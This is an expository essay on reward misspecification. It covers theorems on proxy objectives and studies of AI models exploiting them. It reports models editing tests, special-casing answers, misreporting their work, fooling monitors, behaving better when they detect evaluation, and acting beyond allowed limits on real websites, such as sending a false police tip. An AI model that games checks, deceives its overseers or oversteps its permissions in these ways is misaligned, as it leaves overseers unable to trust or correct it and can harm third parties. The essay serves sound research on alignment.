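Another NeurIPS reviewer rejected the whole setup for a similar reason. It assumed a general-purpose agent, the reviewer wrote, which did not exist and might never exist, whereas engineers build systems for specific tasks and test each objective until performance is acceptable. The first half of this objection is out of date, since companies now sell agents that do many kinds of work. The second half is LeCun's argument, and it holds only if the engineers measure something besides the proxy. In the recommender example, the proxy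 keeps rising after utility has peaked, so engineers who watched only revenue and engagement would conclude that the system was still improving.

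## How much would designers have to specify to make a fixed objective safe?

The theorems about omitted attributes do not establish how much designers would have to specify to make an objective safe. If a few pages of rules were enough, LeCun's competent engineers could write them before switching the machine on. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures the requirement in bits and concludes that nobody could meet it for a sufficiently capable machine.

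Their result concerns objectives that reward outcomes, however the machine achieves them. The alternative is to judge the machine's actions directly, as when it learns to imitate people. Rewarding outcomes lets a designer ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it also leaves the machine free to use methods that nobody considered. In their example, an agent maintains the software of a power grid, and its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This reduces the outage count but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

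Marklund and colleagues accept LeCun's point that designers can usually patch a failure like this once they have identified it. But they worry, as Russell does about the carbon dioxide machine, that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

### A lower bound on what designers must convey

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by imagining two machines. The first has no information about the world or about what people want. An example is a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there while life goes on as before. They call the value of this result the contemporary value, V₀. The second machine has detailed information about the world and is extremely capable, but its objective is unrelated to what people want, so it may rearrange the world into something that suits nobody. They call the average value of its results the primordial value,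 V̄, and expect it to be close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. A safety threshold, V†, lies between the two values, and any performance below it counts as catastrophic.

Marklund and colleagues have since had doubts about the second machine. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, their later paper, calls this kind of definition "problematic" because it depends on what a machine with an unrelated goal would achieve in a particular world. They instead use the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human wishes, such as a Minecraft world with its blocks in random positions. In a small grid world, they calculate a value of about 7.8 if nobody deploys a machine and 0 for the simple course of events. A machine that achieved 3.9 would therefore lose half the value that the world would have had without it.

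The result about bits uses the older definition. It is an inequality:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p_att) × KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2))

- I(r\*; r̂) is the number of bits of information that the proxy, r̂, carries about the true objective, r\*. If designers convey their wishes in a file of fixed length, such as a set of human ratings, the file must be at least this long.
- p_att measures attainability. For each outcome, take the chance that a capable machine could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. p_att is the highest of these chances.
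- σ̄ is the standard deviation of the results that make up V̄. Adding half of it allows for the possibility that some of those results are negative.
- KL(Bern(a) ‖ Bern(b)) compares two biased coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. It equals a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)), which is zero when the coins are alike and grows without limit as b approaches zero.

A proxy with fewer bits than the right-hand side leads a fully capable machine to an average result below the threshold.

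A small example shows where the two factors come from. Suppose that 1 outcome in 100 is safe, and that the outcomes are divided at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. Each outcome then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable. The designers must fix the proxy before they know which group it will be. The machine will find out, then pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. To be sure of safety, the designers therefore need a safe outcome to score highest in all 1,000 groups. Singling out a safe outcome in one group takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Information about one group doesn't help with another, so the total is about 6,600 bits. If the designers settle for a safe result half the time, the KL formula gives 2.3 bits per group, or 2,300 bits in total. In both cases the proxy has to cover every group, although the machine will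 use only the part that covers the attainable one.

### Is 291 megabytes a lot?

A more realistic case keeps V† at 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.01, but gives even the most attainable outcome only a one in a billion chance. The KL factor is still 2.33 bits, so the bound is 2.33 billion bits, or 291 megabytes. A team could not write that much by hand, but it would fit on half a compact disc.

Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure for their coding agent. Each outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. A contingency plan with millions or billions of outcomes would then take millions or billions of terabytes, which they reasonably call prohibitive. But the bound is the number of bits needed to single out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the number needed to write it out. If 1 outcome in 100 is safe,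 singling one out takes fewer than 7 bits, however long the records are. It would take a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe.

That is less absurd than it looks, because almost every possible string of a trillion characters is gibberish and describes no working power grid. But ruling out gibberish requires knowing what ordinary grid logs look like, which has little to do with the subtleties of human values. The theorem requires designers to specify this knowledge because it assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, learning that one outcome is good gives the machine no information about any other, even one that differs only by a millisecond in a single log entry.

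Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but knowing one group's value still doesn't help predict another's. The formula is the same, except that p_att is now the chance of attaining at least one outcome in a group. They doubt that grouping helps much, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. If the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, the group is no easier to attain than a single outcome.

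The result changes completely if some outcomes in a group can be attainable while others are not. Suppose a group contains a billion outcomes, each with an independent one in a billion chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63 percent. If no group has a better chance than that, the bound drops from 2.33 billion bits to fewer than 4. Two nearly identical logs are probably either both attainable or both unattainable. But a group as broad as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" includes so many different futures that a capable machine could almost always reach one of them. The size of the bound therefore depends mostly on how broadly a machine can generalize about what people want, which the theorem takes as given.

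Modern language models also start with a lot of relevant information. A model that trains on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), at 16 bits each, takes in about 200,000 times as many bits as the 291-megabyte bound requires. Most of this text has nothing to do with values, but a tiny fraction would be enough. If human values are complicated but a model can work them out from what people have written, designers may need to supply only a short pointer to what the model has already learned.

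This undermines the conclusion that the information is too hard to supply, since some bits take much less effort than others. It does not refute the theorem, because the proxy must still contain the information, wherever it came from. A short pointer works only because training has already supplied the part that is hard to specify. Text describes the world as well as people's wishes, so a proxy based on it can leave out many contingencies that will never arise. The theorem rules this out by assuming that designers fix the proxy before the machine learns about its environment, and that the proxy contains no information about that environment beyond what human preferences reveal.

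Information about human wishes also helps only if the machine acts on it, which o3 did not do when it cheated. Marklund and colleagues note that their model differs from current practice, in which developers usually stop training a system before they deploy it and the deployed system does not explicitly optimize any objective. They leave to future work whether it behaves as if it did.

### One wrong entry in the table

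Cross and colleagues ask how accurate, rather than how long, an objective must be. In their simplest model, the world has finitely many states, and people give each one a value from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the machine's values differ from the human values in at most a given fraction of states. Cross and colleagues call the machine's values catastrophic if, as its optimizing power grows without limit, the average outcome becomes as bad as any state can be.

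The example is a railroad junction with two approaching trains and two switches. Turning slows a train down, and the trains crash if both turn.

| Setting | Human value | Machine's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The machine is right about three settings out of four, and it crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that in any finite world where people differ in how they value states but consider none of them perfect, a guarantee that allows even one wrong state also allows some catastrophic set of values. Perfect states make such a failure harder. If people rated going straight at a perfect 1, a machine that agreed would have no reason to prefer the crash, so a catastrophic machine would have to be wrong about both settings. In a world that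 varies continuously, no guarantee is strict enough, because a narrow spike in the machine's values at the worst point can fit within any allowance for error.

Most errors are harmless, however. If the machine rated the second setting at 0.2 instead of 0.7, it would still send both trains straight. Suppose that training misrates one setting, chosen at random, and gives it a random value between 0 and 1. The crash gets the highest rating only if it is the misrated setting (a 1 in 4 chance) and its value exceeds 0.9 (a 1 in 10 chance), so the probability of this is 2.5 percent.

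The odds are worse in a larger world. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings. If the values of 1 percent of them are random, about 1,000 wrong settings will have values above 0.9. If no setting is really worth more than 0.9, the machine is practically certain to choose a wrong one, because optimization favors the settings with the most inflated proxy values. The chance that the trains crash then depends on how many of the settings lead to crashes.

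Real training errors are not random, so these proofs, like the one about the restaurant, show only that catastrophic values can exist. Machine learning tends to favor simple functions and may rarely produce anything like the spike, but Cross and colleagues point out that how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. Marklund and colleagues make a stronger claim, about the average result of any proxy with too few bits, but it requires much stronger assumptions about what people value.

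The two groups also mean different things by "catastrophe". In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues object to treating it as the worst possible outcome, because a malicious machine would aim for that, whereas people usually fear a machine that does terrible damage as a by-product.

### The cost of reaching agreement

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) measures how much people and machines would have to communicate to agree on objectives. In this model, N participants start with different beliefs and exchange messages about M objectives. They finish when, with high probability, any two participants' estimates of each objective's average value differ by at most ε. Nayebi proves that in some cases the participants must exchange at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits, however rational they are.

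For five objectives (such as honesty and privacy), ten participants and a margin of 0.01, this comes to about 3,300 bits, or less than a page of text, ignoring a constant factor that the result leaves open. The bound becomes a serious obstacle only if there are a great many objectives, or in the extreme case, one for every state of the world. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should agree on a short list. But a short list is also an incomplete objective, and a machine that optimized it without limit could sacrifice whatever the list omitted.

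For one natural class of methods, the bound also grows with D, the number of states that matter to an objective. It becomes M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the participants' beliefs start. With ν = 0.5 and the same five objectives and ten participants, the junction would require about 260 million bits with 20 switches and about 3 × 10²⁰ bits with 60. These are worst cases, and Nayebi also proves that the participants can always reach agreement eventually.

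Nayebi calls reward hacking "globally inevitable" for systems that learn from a limited number of examples, because in a large world those examples will miss rare, high-stakes states. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the cases that matter most for safety. An inspector who checked 10,000 of the 1,048,576 settings at random would have about a 1 percent chance of including any particular one. A railroad engineer would first check the settings that cause crashes. LeCun could accept this advice without changing his position if engineers can recognize the dangerous cases in advance.

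### Optimizing less

The results about catastrophic proxies assume a machine that optimizes as hard as it can. Marklund and colleagues show that a crude proxy can still be useful to a machine that holds back. They start from a probability distribution P₀ over harmless policies and choose a new distribution P that maximizes

λ × (average proxy score) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

The KL term is a penalty for moving away from P₀, and λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the machine keeps to the harmless policies, and as λ grows it comes to optimize only the proxy. Their theorem, Goldilocks' Law, holds if there is some chance that the harmless policies differ in how good they really are. In that case, some combination of proxy and pressure makes the machine do better than V₀, however few bits the designers can convey.

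In the railroad example, suppose the present operators choose each of the three safe settings 33 percent of the time and cause a crash 1 percent of the time. A machine starts from these habits and optimizes the faulty values in the table above. The penalty multiplies the probability of each setting by e raised to the power of λ times its proxy score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

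| Pressure (λ) | Average proxy score | Average human value | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 82% |

Moderate pressure helps because the machine mostly learns to stop turning trains unnecessarily. Beyond a pressure of about 9, the extra crashes outweigh this benefit. The proxy score rises with pressure throughout the table, so designers could not use it to find the right setting. Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a good setting exists, but not that anyone can find it or that the improvement will be large. Even the best setting here makes crashes several times as likely as before, which no railroad would accept. This increase is not apparent in the average because a crash is only 0.9 worse than a perfectly smooth run on the table's scale of human values.

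Developers already limit optimization in two ways. When they train a language model with rewards, they often penalize it for straying too far from the model they started with, much as in the formula above. They also use early stopping, which means ending training before the system has learned to exploit its reward fully. As with the recommender, it is hard to know when to stop.

Cross and colleagues recommend another design, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the best one. If the railroad machine picked from the top tenth of what the operators already do, it would go straight 90 percent of the time and crash 10 percent of the time. That is a bad result, but this quantilizer can never make an action more than ten times as likely as it was with the operators, even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous.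 The protection therefore depends on how rarely the operators already take dangerous actions. If they caused a crash once in a million runs, the machine would cause one at most once in 100,000.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee that depends on how well the proxy matches the true objective. They assume that the two have a correlation c in the situations that a trusted reference policy encounters. The proxy may be completely wrong elsewhere. Instead of trusting the proxy, they train a new policy to do as well as possible under the worst true objective that fits this correlation. Its improvement over the reference policy is then at least

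c × E − √(1 − c²) × √(χ² − E²)

Here E is how far the new policy raises the average proxy score, in standard deviations, and χ² measures how much its behavior differs from the reference policy's. With a correlation of c = 0.8 and E = 1, a policy with χ² = 2 is certain to improve on the reference policy by at least 0.2 standard deviations. If χ² is 5, the formula gives −0.4, so the new policy may be worse than the reference policy. In five simulated environments, policies trained this way had better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy. However, designers have to assume a value for c, because they cannot observe the true objective. The guarantee also fails if the new policy does anything that the reference policy never does.

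All these methods give up some of what people want from a powerful machine. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and describe reducing the risk without losing capability as an open problem. They suggest continuing to update the objective while the machine works, but their theorems do not cover that approach. The loss is greatest for the tasks that make outcome-based objectives attractive. Suppose that curing a disease depends on a step that the reference policy takes once in a million decisions, and that the new policy takes it every time. χ² is then about a million, and with a correlation of 0.8, Liu and colleagues' formula guarantees an improvement only if the proxy score is more than 600 standard deviations above average.

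## Do more capable systems exploit wrong objectives more?

Limiting optimization reduces performance, so developers need to know how much worse exploitation gets when a more capable system optimizes freely. Russell expects exploitation to grow with capability, while LeCun expects it to shrink as engineers learn from their mistakes. AI systems have become far more capable since 2022, but engineers have also learned a lot, so released models reflect both effects. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers have to keep the objective fixed and change only the system that optimizes it.

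### Stronger programs with the same objective

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulations. Their programs drove some of the cars on a road network, set social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, gave insulin to a diabetic patient, and flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They chose a true reward function for each task and wrote nine faulty proxies in all. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and some measured the right quantity over too small an area. They then made the programs more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. In some experiments they instead trained the programs for longer, allowed finer control or supplied better observations.

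For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the programs became more capable, and for four of them it fell suddenly. In one case, cars had to join a highway from a ramp, and the proxy was average speed instead of average commute time. Small networks let their car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp.

An example with invented numbers shows why this raises average speed. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and each has 10 miles to go. If the car on the ramp merges, everyone drives at 50 miles per hour and arrives in 12 minutes. If it stops, the others drive at 60 and arrive in 10 minutes. Average speed, including the stopped car, rises from 50 to 57. But if the stopped car takes an hour to arrive, the average journey lengthens from 12 to 12.5 minutes.

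The sudden drops are a problem for LeCun's argument, because engineers who had watched only the smaller networks would have seen nothing to correct. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would not have helped much either, because it was positive in most of the cases where exploitation occurred.

With the other four proxies, though, greater capability did not reduce the true reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. One of the five declines is also debatable. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, which the proxy rewarded, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they took the true objective to be the patient's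 costs, and many patients would disagree. The researchers deliberately wrote faulty proxies, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real objectives fail this way.

### Pushing harder on a learned reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the quality of a language model's answers changes as the model is trained harder to score well with a reward model, a separate model that predicts people's preferences. Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and its scores counted as the true objective. It compared the two answers in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and scored the resulting answers with the large one.

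They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The alternative was reinforcement learning. In both cases the true score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the change in the true score closely followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

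reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how much optimization helps at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy becomes unreliable. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

The decline can be slow. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best n is about 1,400, but a developer would have to sample about 200 billion answers per question to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each step starts from the model that earlier steps have changed.

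Gao and colleagues' results partly support each side. Russell would predict the rise and fall in the true score, since a good enough proxy became a bad one under further optimization. But β shrank smoothly as the reward models got larger, so engineers who build a better proxy can optimize it harder. The researchers also calculated that replacing the reward model k times during training would add βd log k to the final true score, if α and β stay the same each time. Going from one replacement to ten would then add as much as going from ten to a hundred.

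A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion, and the true score peaked at almost the same distance for both. Russell's prediction failed in this comparison, but it was brief and covered only two sizes, whereas Pan and colleagues varied size at least a hundredfold. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

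*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise-and-fall curve in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, so this crude kind of exploitation was worse in the weaker models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of comparisons. A developer therefore cannot use their formulas to work out how many comparisons to collect before optimizing to a given distance.

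### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Developers now also train language models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. To measure how often models exploit such tests, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests in two existing collections of programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. In one task, a function should return 2, but the altered test passes only if it returns 3. The models were told to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counted as cheating.

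GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the tasks from real software projects when the researchers changed one expected answer in the tests. When they instead added a test that contradicted an existing one, GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 percent and o3 on 49 percent. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a test and returned a special answer, or that counted how many times the test had called it and changed its answer based on the count. GPT-5 once created a value that the program would treat as equal to any text.

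More capable models generally cheated more, possibly because cheating also takes skill. Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, perhaps because even cheating on a large program requires some understanding of it. But Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's models improved less in this way.

The rates also depended heavily on the task, tools and instructions. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9 percent of short, self-contained problems with one changed answer. On short problems with contradictory tests, it cheated 92 percent of the time under loose instructions and 1 percent under the strictest. o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time under the strictest instructions. In the software projects, letting a model stop and call for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent but made much less difference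 to Opus 4.1. In METR's tests, o3 had mostly ignored requests not to cheat, so neither result holds for all tasks.

### Successive models

Several figures from 2026 show newer models cheating less. *Reward Hacking* summarizes tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which the model's April *System Card* (2026) described as Anthropic's most capable so far. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a later system card's figure for dishonest summaries of coding work. In November, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) compared two versions of Claude Fable on a honeypot, a task that deliberately includes an opportunity to cheat.

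| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Opus 4.6: 45% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Opus 4.6: 24% | Mythos Preview: 13.3% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Mythos Preview: 3.8% |
| Dishonest summaries of code | Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Fable 5: 4.6% |
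| Honeypot | Fable 5.1: 57% | Fable 5.2: 34% |

On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model, Opus 5.5. Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents Fable 5.2 as better than its predecessors at coding and reasoning. In December, Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. These are the best figures for LeCun's side, because measured exploitation falls as capability rises.

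Other measurements from the same year suggest the opposite. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, compared models' scores on the usual version of a coding benchmark with their scores on a stricter version. Opus 4.8's score fell from 91 to 82 percent. Cursor concluded in July that reward hacking was far more common in newer models than in older ones, although OpenAI's GPT models did not show the same increase. Cursor sells a competing model, but it reported that its own model had the largest gap on a related benchmark.

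That month the UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 such tasks. Without a warning, 37.1 percent of the successful attempts involved cheating. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs and 3.4 percent of successful attempts, but these figures are not directly comparable because the audits covered different models and counted differently.

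People also disagree about what counts as exploiting an objective. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic on a test in which that model found and used a loophole in an airline's policy to help a customer. The benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic praised it as creative problem solving, but added that cleverly getting around a constraint could count as reward hacking in other contexts. Wording the policy more explicitly stopped the behavior.

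### Why a lower rate may mislead

A model may behave better on a test because it recognizes the test. peralice added one sentence to the start of the honeypot's instructions, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent, but Fable 5.2's fell from 34 to 7 percent. If Fable 5.2 can also recognize some honeypots without being told, its 10 percent average underestimates how often it ordinarily cheats. peralice calls these results tentative, and they come from a single honeypot.

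Companies see signs of the same problem. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Anthropic examines models' internal activity for signs that awareness of a test influenced a real choice. It found such signs in 43 percent of its audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). As cheema points out, Anthropic does not say how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

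Developers can also train a model to stop using familiar tricks without removing others. When peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose scoring had known flaws, the model exploited them. It tailored its code to the test cases and did much of the work outside the part the scoring program measured. Kouremetis saw a similar shift with stricter instructions, which cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent of attempts. Models that still cheated searched the web less and probed the testing system more, and four models cheated more often than before. A test for known tricks is a proxy for honesty, and a developer who optimizes for the test score can widen the gap between that score and the model's honesty.

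The sudden drops in Pan and colleagues' simulations are another reason not to assume that a downward trend will continue. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment the possibility that models' tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### Rarer, but harder to spot

Exploitation can do more harm even as it becomes rarer. Suppose a model cheats on 300 of 1,000 tasks, reviewers miss a fifth of the cases, and each missed case takes an hour to repair, for a total of 60 hours. Its successor cheats on only 100 tasks, but reviewers miss three-fifths of the cases and each takes five hours to repair, for a total of 300 hours. These numbers are invented, but there is evidence that cheating is getting harder to spot.

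In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, language models that monitored other models caught 86 to 89 percent of cheats on short problems but only 42 to 65 percent in larger software projects, which are closer to the work that companies now give to agents. Opus 4.1 fooled one monitor by explaining that it had kept an outdated setting for "backward compatibility", when the task was to stop using that setting.

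Monitors also rely on what a model writes about its reasoning. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, cite results for AI judges that wrongly flag 5 percent of honest runs. The judges caught 62 percent of hacks when they could read the agent's reasoning, and 44 percent when they saw only its actions. If 100 runs in 10,000 are hacks, judges that see only actions would catch 44 of them and wrongly flag 495 honest runs. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

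Models' own accounts of their work are not reliable evidence of whether they cheated. Although o3 admitted its cheating to METR, most of the models that AISI tested in 2026 would not admit to theirs, Constantin reports. Fable 5.2 described its solutions so convincingly that peralice at first took several of its cheats for errors by the grading program, but the code used different numbers from those the model had described. A less careful reader would have recorded those runs as honest, making the published cheating rate even lower.

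Pan and colleagues tried to detect exploitation without relying on words. They compared a program's actions with those of a weaker program that people had already approved, and treated large differences as a warning. One detector scored 88 percent on the COVID simulation, where guessing would score 50, but only 57 percent on one of the traffic problems. Another did worse than guessing on the COVID simulation but scored 89 percent on a different traffic problem. Engineers would have needed to know what the exploitation looked like to choose the right detector.

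### How much damage one case does

A cheating rate counts a model that fakes one test result the same as a model that attacks a company. The difference in damage comes largely from what the system can access. The CoastRunners boat and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were both pursuing a better score, but only the agents had the skill to attack real computers and a route to the internet. A more capable system can do more damage with the same access, and its owners have more reason to grant it access.

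In Anthropic's own 2026 assessments, its models' cheating rates fell on the tests in the table. But in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents involving its models. A few serious incidents cannot establish a trend in average damage, particularly when companies are deploying many more agents than before.

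### Explanations and anecdotes

In an April 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues propose the Proxy Compression Hypothesis to explain why exploitation should get worse. Because a single score leaves out so much, a valid proof and a fabricated one can earn the same reward. Optimization then favors whichever is easier to produce. As the model and its evaluator adapt to each other, they may come to share blind spots rather than remove them.

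Wang and colleagues expect exploitation to progress through four levels as models improve. A model would first exploit surface features such as length, then fake its reasoning, then exploit weaknesses in its judge, and finally tamper with the tests, logs or cameras that people use to observe it. Examples exist at every level, but they did not appear in that order. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand from 2017 that learned only to appear to grasp a ball, which fooled the people watching it long before language models could fake a proof. The hypothesis explains how greater capability could worsen exploitation, but the falling rates for newer Claude models show that training can outweigh this effect, at least on the behavior the tests measure.

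In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues argue from 26 anecdotes that represent the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts. The anecdotes mostly exclude staged tests of whether a model will blackmail or deceive someone, so the surprises generally arose while researchers were trying to do something else. The collection is therefore good evidence that exploitation occurs in many kinds of system. In one case, a network had to turn aerial photographs into maps and then reconstruct the photographs. It hid the missing details in the maps as a pattern too faint for people to see. The network had no concept of deception, so a system does not need to be clever to produce an exploit that is hard to spot.

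Dharna and colleagues also claim that the abilities of today's large models can "supercharge" older failures. Their anecdotes can illustrate this but not establish it, because researchers remember and report the surprising runs, and nobody counted the ordinary ones. Twenty-six cases could come from a thousand training runs or ten million. The number of anecdotes would also grow if people trained more systems, even if each system were less likely to misbehave.

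The cases are more informative about what happens after a fix. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders first won by picking up a wall and running away with it indefinitely. The researchers enclosed the playing area and penalized leaving it. Later, both sides learned to exploit errors in the simulated physics. The seekers rode on top of boxes to get into the hiders' shelters, and the hiders pushed ramps out through the walls. A program learning to play Pokémon was easier to correct. Its designer had rewarded it for seeing new images, so it stood in the first town and watched the animated water and flowers. After he raised the threshold for what counted as new, it began exploring the rest of the map.

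## What does test-and-fix correction need in order to work?

The designer of the Pokémon program could see it standing in the first town. Nothing bad happened while it stood there, and he could stop it, work out what was wrong with the reward and try again. Test-and-fix iteration, which means running a system, observing its failures, changing its objective or training and repeating, is easy in those circumstances. It depends on seven conditions:

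1. People notice the failure.
2. The failure appears in testing, before deployment.
3. People can still change or stop the system.
4. The fix reaches the cause.
5. Someone has a reason to make the fix.
6. Correction is faster than the harm.
7. The early failures are survivable.

Aviation, which LeCun likes to compare with AI, meets most of them. A crash is visible and local, and investigators who do not work for the manufacturer examine the wreckage while other planes of the same type stay on the ground. The process can work even when a condition or two is missing. The Comet, the first jet airliner, had passed its tests when one broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954. The airline grounded its fleet, engineers made dozens of modifications without knowing the cause, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up. Investigators then put a fuselage in a tank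 of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate thousands of flights, until the cabin split from metal fatigue. The original tests had not revealed this weakness, and the modifications had not fixed it. The two crashes killed 56 people, but manufacturers now knew what to change.

### Noticing

Unlike plane crashes, many AI failures leave only a record that someone has to look for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, shows how long it can take to find them. It describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites. They exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a browsing tool. Some of the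 websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false homicide tip through a Philadelphia police web form after Anthropic asked it to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". This omission illustrates Russell's point about gaps in lists of prohibitions.

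The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic found it in its own test logs 72 days later, on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police nine days after that, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police, who had not spotted the tip because it had gone to spam, called the delay "unacceptable".

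Anthropic eventually noticed because it keeps logs and searched them. But for ten weeks it had no reason to change the instructions, and the same gap could have produced more false tips. The delay did little damage only because no detective had read the tip.

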